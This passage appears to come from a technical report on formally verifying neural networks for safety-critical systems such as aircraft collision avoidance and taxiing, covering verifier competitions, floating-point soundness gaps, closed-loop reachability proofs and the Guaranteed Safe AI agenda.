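Reluplex extends simplex, the standard linear programming algorithm, which assigns a starting value to every variable and then repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex represents each unit with two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after, and temporarily allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs these mismatches like other violated constraints, and splits the problem into cases by a unit's sign only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds determined the signs of all the others. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

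They then tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
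| For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Advice is consistent within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

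The counterexamples to the second property, found in 35 networks, came from a faulty specification. The researchers decided that these networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the team planned to retrain the network. None of the ten properties covers whether the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move.

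### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

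α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main track in 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

The competition still uses the ten ACAS Xu properties and now checks the first four on all 45 networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, with less than two minutes for each, and found that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property.

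The table gives the winner's results on some of the other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Region covered | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | All states within stated bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
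| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not stated | Small changes to one image | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about the 138-million-parameter network, although some of them involved changes to only a single pixel. It failed to settle more than a third of the questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

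The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of the instances concern two small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. But the α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer set and had removed images from it that a basic method could easily verify. An applicant therefore cannot take 94% as the chance of settling a property of a new network.

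#### Wrong answers

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. They counted missing or invalid counterexamples as incorrect, so the totals overstate the number of false proofs. Most of the incorrect results came from Agate, a new tool, which had 955. Its developer attributes these largely to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

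A clean record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The makers of that set had already removed most of the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. Ten of ACT's results elsewhere in the competition were counted as incorrect. All 200 of its proofs may be valid, but the score does not establish that they are.

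Two other sets address this weakness. One encodes 100 logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its makers planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's only incorrect result came on SoundnessBench.

A tool that makes few errors is not necessarily sound, either. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, looks for the extreme outputs and reports a property as true if they all satisfy it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet only two of its answers counted as incorrect. An applicant who wants credit for a proof under DO-333 would need an argument about how the verifier works as well as a good competition record.

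### One image or the whole domain

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, f gives x the same label as x₀

The condition means that no single input value may change by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness at five points. At one point they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 but proved robustness for δ = 0.025, so the largest safe disturbance lies between the two. Proof time rose steeply with δ. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

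For images, the regions are tiny. In the vision transformer problems, each of 3,072 colour values may change by up to 1/255 of its full range. Such a region fills less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible inputs. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem, but a second photograph of the same scene would still usually fall outside the region. Another set of problems lets the camera move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs of this kind are the "local evaluations" that EASA's guidance mentions.

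Proofs also fail for many of the images tested. Konstantin Kaulen trained several classifiers with methods meant to make them provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With disturbances of 2/255, the best CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but only 66.0% were both correct and provably robust. With disturbances of 8/255, the highest such share was 35.5%. The 66.0% is a statistic about a sample of images, so it doesn't establish whether the network is robust on any other image, although the verifier can be run on that image too.

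A property over the whole domain, which is not centered on any one example, might state that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in an encounter with an intruder directly ahead. Verifiers can prove such properties for networks with few inputs, as the ACAS Xu results show, although those results cover only chosen parts of the domain. Coverage is broader for the control systems in the table, whose states have two to six dimensions, because the property must hold in every state within the stated bounds.

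Robustness also has a global version, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the domain, produce outputs within ε of each other. Katz and colleagues expressed this using two copies of the network with slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of units, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region, so they could prove the property only for small networks. The competition's latest specification format, introduced in 2026, can describe several networks or several runs of the same one, which the previous version could not.

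One benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's creators attached a second network, which generates the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, so a verifier can cover the generated images for a whole range of positions in one proof. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's problems in 2026.

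Such a proof covers every image the second network can generate. If that network never generates a wet taxiway or low sun, the proof does not cover those conditions, however wide the range of positions. The applicant then faces the same model error as with a simulator and needs the same kind of evidence that the generated images resemble real ones.

### Why the worst case is hard

Better engineering has made verifiers thousands of times faster, but Katz and colleagues gave a reason to expect that some networks will always be too hard for them. They showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, would also give fast solutions to many problems that have no known fast method.

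The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its entries is true and 0 otherwise. The network represents the negation of a variable x as 1 − x. It adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that proves the sum is always less than n has therefore shown that the puzzle has no solution.

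The argument works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a verifier normally handles continuous ranges. The condition that Katz and colleagues added to enforce this permits every value between 0 and 1. The argument is easy to repair. A second output can sum x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and the specification can require the sum to be zero. This forces each variable to be 0 or 1, because the expression is zero at those two values and positive between them.

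Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can settle every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size if P and NP are different. Most researchers believe they are, but no one has proved it.

Practical networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. On the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, a negligible fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable cases. Developers can make verification easier by choosing a small network and training it to keep its bounds tight. A property may remain unsettled only because of the verifier's limits, but the applicant still has no proof.

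### Real numbers and rounded ones

A verifier normally proves its result for a network that calculates with real numbers. The program in an aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after every operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 (2²⁴) plus 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of the operations matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

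Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum whose result depends on the precision or order of the calculation. Further units use that result to switch the classifier to wrong answers. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor and with the same software library.

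They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on five such networks. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest order-dependent one. All of them detected it in the easiest order-dependent network, and four detected it in the intermediate one. The verifiers' results were correct for the real-number network, which differs from the one that runs.

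None of the eight software and hardware set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the most difficult network. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is hard to know every order in which a complex system might add numbers. This argument is convincing for a graphics processor in a data centre, where the order can change from one run to the next. It is less convincing for aircraft equipment with a fixed processor and program, since the applicant may be able to show which order it uses.

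These networks were also built by an attacker. To find out whether ordinary networks are at risk, Murray (2026) examined a program that certifies local robustness in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Tobler and colleagues built and formally verified the program, which calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding. Murray searched for false certificates, in which the program certifies an input as robust but the network, when run, gives a nearby input a different label.

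On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for disturbances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual disturbances of 0.14 to 0.3, the search found none among the certified test images. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the huge values cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For similarly altered versions of the other two classifiers, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false.

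For a normally trained network, rounding is probably a small risk compared with a wrong specification. But the certifier issued nearly the same certificates for the altered digit classifier as for the original, so a certificate alone cannot show whether an applicant's network has been altered. This matters more if another company supplied the weights.

Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset its equations when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Rounding also complicates how the competition judges answers. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, but it can miss the output condition by up to 0.0001 and still earn full points. In such cases the organisers do not penalise a tool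 that claimed a proof, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same question and both score.

### Making proofs hold for the real program

The most direct remedy is to include rounding in the proof. The certifier that Murray tested accepts an input x if

m(x) > L · ε

Here m(x) is the margin between the highest score and any other, ε is the size of the disturbance, and L, a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. Rounding breaks this argument because it can move the outputs by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, which no value of L allows for. Murray's method keeps L but adds to the required margin an amount that bounds the effect of rounding at every input within ε of x.

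The stricter test rejected every false certificate that the searches had found, and it takes milliseconds per input. It reduced the share of provably robust images only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 classifier, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray's method proves only local robustness and applies only to networks whose activation functions, like ReLU, introduce no rounding. It also assumes a standard form of rounding, which an applicant would have to confirm that the aircraft's processor uses.

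The developers of PyRAT, a general verifier, say that it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues show that this is enough only if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program, or covers every order that could occur. They also describe fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as an alternative with bounded rounding errors.

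None of this protects an applicant from a bug in the verifier. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is a large program that runs on graphics processors and, for some problems, calls commercial solvers. A reviewer could hardly inspect all of it. Running a second, independently written verifier would catch some bugs, but not a mistake that both share, such as the assumption of real-number arithmetic, which caused errors in all eight verifiers in the tests by Szász and colleagues.

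With proof certificates, the reviewer would have to trust much less code. A counterexample is already a certificate, because anyone can run the network on it. For a property that holds, the verifier would record its splits and, for each final case, the inequalities that rule out a violation. In the two-unit example, the record would contain one split. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then y = x₁ + x₂, which can't be negative because neither input is negative. If x₁ + x₂ > 1, then y = 1, so y again can't be negative. A simple program can check each step without repeating the search that found it. Katz and colleagues listed such certificates as future work in 2017. Several groups have since developed methods to produce them, but Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

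The checking program could have bugs too, but it can be small enough to verify formally. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier, but it still issued false certificates because they had proved it correct for a network that computes without rounding. Murray's theory does allow for rounding, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked it, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. An applicant would want a verified program whose proof covers the arithmetic of the actual equipment.

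## Formal proof about the controlled system and its surroundings

A proof about a network and its arithmetic leaves out the aircraft, the pilot and the other traffic. In one VerticalCAS benchmark, the ownship is about 130 feet above the intruder and descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the networks output advisories to stop descending or to climb. If the pilot pulls up at 9.4 feet per second squared, the ownship loses another 27 feet before it levels off (v²/2a) and stays more than 100 feet above the intruder. At 8 feet per second squared, it loses about 32 feet and can end up only 98 feet above the intruder, which breaks the 100-foot limit even though the advice is suitable in both cases.

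Researchers prove properties of the closed loop, which consists of the network, the vehicle it controls and a model of the surroundings.

### Reachability, one control period at a time

The most common method works with the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can get into from a given set of starting states. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a larger set with a simpler shape:

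1. The user describes the starting states, usually as a range for each variable.
2. The tool bounds the outputs that the network can produce anywhere in that set, by bound propagation.
3. From the equations of motion, it encloses every state the system could reach during the next control period (often 0.1 seconds) under any of those outputs.
4. It checks whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states. If not, the enclosure at the end of the period becomes the new starting set, and the tool returns to step 2.

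If the enclosure of the reachable set stays clear of the unsafe states until the chosen time limit, no starting state leads to a failure before then. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the system may still be safe, because the true reachable set is smaller than the enclosure. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that ends in failure, so several tools look for one by simulating random runs before they attempt a proof.

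Every enclosure includes some states that the system can't reach, and the tool computes the next enclosure from those as well. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and at every step a network moves the car back by half that distance. From any start within 1 metre, the car is within a millimetre of the centre after ten steps. A crude tool would take the range of x, from −1 to 1, and the range of the correction, from −0.5 to 0.5, and add them to get −1.5 to 1.5. This range allows for the network steering a car at the right-hand edge further right, which it never does. The enclosure grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends 58 metres to either side.

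Better tools track how the correction depends on the state. If a tool records the correction as −x/2, give or take 1 centimetre, the enclosure shrinks to about 2 centimetres either side of the centre. Splitting the starting set into 20 pieces also helps, and gives even the crude tool a range of −0.55 to 0.55 after the first step. But splitting each of six variables into 20 pieces produces 64 million cases.

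### Barrier certificates

Reachability covers only a limited period, whereas a barrier certificate can cover all future time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x one step later

The system starts in the region where B is at most zero and can never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. Because the third condition concerns a single step, no error builds up over time. The hard part is finding a suitable B.

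*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, illustrates such a proof with a small example. A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 metres either side of its centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network uses readings from a position sensor to correct its sideways speed. The proof shows that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

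Let y be the car's position, v its own sideways speed and w the speed the wind adds. In each step, the wind shifts to w′, the car moves by v + w′, and the network adds a correction c to v. Written as a barrier certificate, the proof uses

B = max(|y + v + w| − 2, |y| − 3)

A car that starts on the centre line in still air has B = −2, and any car off the road has a positive B. For the third condition, suppose B is at most zero. The sum y + v + w is where the car would be after the next step if the wind did not change. That point is within 2 metres of the centre, and a change in the wind adds at most 1, so the new position y′ is still on the road. The new value of the sum is

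y′ + v′ + w′ = 2y′ − y + c

because the car has just moved by v + w′ = y′ − y. This value must again be within 2. A neural network verifier shows that |2s′ − s + c| < 1.25 for any two successive sensor readings s and s′ within 3.25 metres of the centre. Replacing readings with true positions changes the expression by at most three sensor errors, or 0.75, and 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.

Only the inequality about c concerns the network. Daggitt and colleagues proved the rest in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof). They call the difficulty of joining the two parts the "embedding gap". The network takes inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier works with 0.90625 where the proof about the road uses 3.25 metres. If the conversion were wrong, both proofs could be valid and still not fit together. Their tool, Vehicle, generates both versions from one specification.

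This proof has no margin. If the wind could shift by 1.1, the proof would fail, although a particular network might still keep the car on the road.

### What tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is the yearly competition for closed-loop proofs. In 2026, according to Sasaki and colleagues, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, far smaller than some networks that tools can verify in isolation.

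| System | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| VerticalCAS | 10 s | Proved for slow descents, counterexamples for fast ones |
| Oscillating cart, simple car, attitude control | 3–20 s | Proved by at least three tools |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | Proved by three tools, counterexample from the fourth |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 1 s and 0.4 s | One proved, counterexample for the other |
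| Aeroplane | 2 s | Counterexample |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 6 s | Both proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | Proved by one tool for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved for the full starting set |

For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time". JuliaReach produced a proof only with the range of starting speeds halved. For the pole on a cart, CORA needed each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. The cart's network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds needs 500 steps, each with its own error.

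Training can make a controller easier to verify. The robot benchmark has one controller trained in the ordinary way and another trained on whole sets of states at once. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained one.

On the single pendulum benchmark, the result depended on how the network's timing was modelled. Three tools proved the property for a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. immrax can only model a network that acts continuously, and it found a run of that system that violates the property. Both results are correct, because they concern different systems.

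*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous round, in which five tools were run on the same benchmarks. The four used again in 2026 proved almost exactly the same things, although JuliaReach was often several times faster.

#### VerticalCAS in the loop

The VerticalCAS benchmark starts with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below the ownship and 25 seconds away. It assumes that the intruder flies level, the ownship keeps a constant horizontal speed, and the pilot obeys each advisory within the same second. In practice, pilots near large US airports responded to only 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend.

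For most advisories, the benchmark lets the pilot choose among three accelerations at every step. Following every sequence of choices takes a lot of computation, so the tools used a fixed rule under which the pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
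| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Counterexample |
| 25.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 28.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The benchmark requires 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the first ten seconds, when the intruder is still at least 15 seconds away. The counterexamples therefore show aircraft coming close in altitude early on, not near mid-air collisions. The proofs do not cover the last 15 seconds, when a collision could happen. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proofs covered much wider ranges of encounters, though under their own limits on how pilots accelerate.

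#### Cruise control in the loop

In the cruise control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind a slightly faster car. The car in front begins to brake. The tools must prove that, for five seconds, the gap stays above a safe distance of 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at 30 metres per second. All four tools proved this, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds of computing.

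The model assumes that the car in front decelerates at about 2 metres per second squared, but hard braking on a dry road can be about four times as strong. Under the benchmark's equations, even a car that held its speed would pass the benchmark, because the gap would shrink by only about 12 metres in five seconds, to no less than about 67 metres. So the proof rules out a controller that accelerates hard towards the car in front, but not one that never brakes.

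### Replacing the camera

The controllers in these benchmarks receive exact numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A controller that steers by camera receives pixels, and a proof about it needs a description of every image it might receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) explains the difficulty for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz of Reluplex.) A range of positions and a range of headings describe the aircraft's possible states, but describing the possible images would require defining all the arrays of pixels that look like a runway.

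*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there are no established methods for modelling the range of real-world images a system might meet. Local robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from one photograph, but the view changes as an aircraft moves. Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with something they can describe. Many have used TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping a taxiing aircraft near the centre line, or smaller networks that do the same job.

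#### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues built the image generator that the taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP now uses. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the originals. Its inputs are the aircraft's position p across the runway, its heading θ, and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Its images are 8 by 16 pixels, the size the controller uses. The team joined a simplified version of the generator to the controller.

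They then divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for VerticalCAS. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command for any image the generator could draw there. Equations of motion turned these limits into a list of cells the aircraft could enter next. The furthest to one side that it could get in a time Δt at speed v, for instance, is

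p_max + v · Δt · sin θ_max

The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

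These results hold only for images the generator can produce. The team trained it on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of a single runway. To check how well it captured them, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image it could produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the edge line. This test could not reveal anything missing from the training images, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values gave odd-looking images, so the proof covers less variation than the generator can produce.

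The taxiing problem also shows how enclosures grow in practice. Cai, Fan and Bak tried it with larger cells in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They could not prove the aircraft safe at 3 seconds when they analysed one step at a time, but they could when they treated two steps as a single calculation, which keeps the link between the steps.

The VNN-COMP benchmark uses a less demanding property. According to Ladner and colleagues, it requires the combined network's output to stay close to a simpler linear model. Proving this does not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

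#### A complete proof about poor images

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a harder problem, in which a car must stop before it hits an obstacle. They divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues, using a GAN in place of a greyscale camera, had left 3,868 of these cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

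However, that GAN's images only weakly resemble a real camera's view. Their structural similarity to pictures held out of training is 0.449, where 1 means identical. Their average brightness is about right, but they lose the layout of the scene. The proof is complete for a car that sees these images instead of a real camera's.

To get closer, they built a replacement they call a stochastic world model. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a stated range of conditions. For colour images it scores 0.823. After 550 hours, they had used this model to prove 4,677 cells safe and find failures in 3,498, but nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. They tested the model only against simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

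More accurate perception also made safety harder to prove. The most accurate of three networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle was wrong by 17 centimetres on average, and only 10 cells could be proved safe with it within ten hours. With a network whose average error was 38 centimetres, 120 cells could be proved safe. A developer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate network, even though it may make the real car less safe.

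#### A table of errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's TaxiNet network on 11,108 pictures and counted how often it mistook one situation for another. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network's output was "straight ahead" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. They used these frequencies in place of the camera and the network, so they did not have to model images. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees off course.

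A short calculation with their figures shows how errors combine. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is about a 27% chance that the controller turns right, mostly because the network reports a heading to the left. This puts the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right, where there is a 3.7% chance that further errors make the controller turn right again and take the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability that the controller turns right at both decisions is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

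That is far too high for an aircraft in service, although the model is coarse, with only five positions and three headings. Its probabilities also depend on the pictures, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are independent samples from a mix of images that never changes. The table of errors could be quite different on a wet evening. The table is also an estimate, and when they tried to calculate the resulting uncertainty, their program could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

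#### Leaving perception out

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the same group (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) left the camera and the network out of the analysis and asked what the rest of the system needs from them. They first checked that the aircraft is safe when perception is perfect, which exposes any faults in the controller. Then they worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of position estimates that keeps the aircraft out of them.

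The result is the weakest sufficient assumption, meaning that the system is safe exactly when the network satisfies it. The sensor's limit of 0.25 metres serves a similar purpose for the crosswind car, though Daggitt and colleagues chose it themselves.

An applicant would still have to show that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, which the researchers consider infeasible to prove formally. They suggest using the assumption as a requirement in training and testing, or checking it during operation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) criticizes guarantees for camera-based systems more generally for depending on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution.

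### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more general AI systems, an idea David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

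The cruise control benchmark already has all three: equations for two cars, a safe distance, and a tool such as CORA. Dalrymple and colleagues differ from the competition's organisers mainly in ambition. They want the world model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where possible, to err on the side of caution by including more outcomes than can really occur.

Critics reply that nobody has such a guarantee for any engineered system in the physical world. The formal proofs engineers use today cover the software. The proof for Line 14 of the Paris Métro shows that the program follows its specification, but not that the brakes work or that the track is clear. Physics and biology have no complete set of rules for deriving what will happen, and even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions well enough. On this view, a calculation about a physical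 system is an estimate, and calling it a guarantee encourages too much trust in it.

One answer is that the proposal's guarantees hold only relative to a world model, which needs only enough detail for the specification in question. A cautious model can also be wrong in many details without harm. For example, the proof about the crosswind car holds for every pattern of wind within the limit, so it doesn't require a weather forecast.

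Another answer is that many useful specifications are narrow. Proving that a DNA synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens would require only a model of the software, plus evidence that nobody can bypass the software. A proof that the synthesiser makes nothing harmful would require a model of the human body.

These answers work where a few measurable limits capture what matters. They are much less useful for a camera on a taxiway, where researchers cannot yet define a cautious set of images. Even with these answers, the critics' central point holds, because the step from the model to the world depends on measurement and judgement. Aircraft certification already relies on both, and the FAA regards a purely numerical analysis as insufficient for catastrophic failures. An authority could accept such a guarantee as one piece of evidence, but not as a reason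 to skip the tests.

#### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a checking system of this kind.

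The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications but let the first round finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the programme ends in 2027.

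ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks, not to any failure in modelling the physical world. But the new focus is on software, where the model is easiest to trust because the source code is already an exact description of most of what matters. Energy grids and supply chains are still possible applications, but the programme will probably end without showing whether the approach works for a vehicle on a public road.

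### When machines write the proofs

Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to find. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

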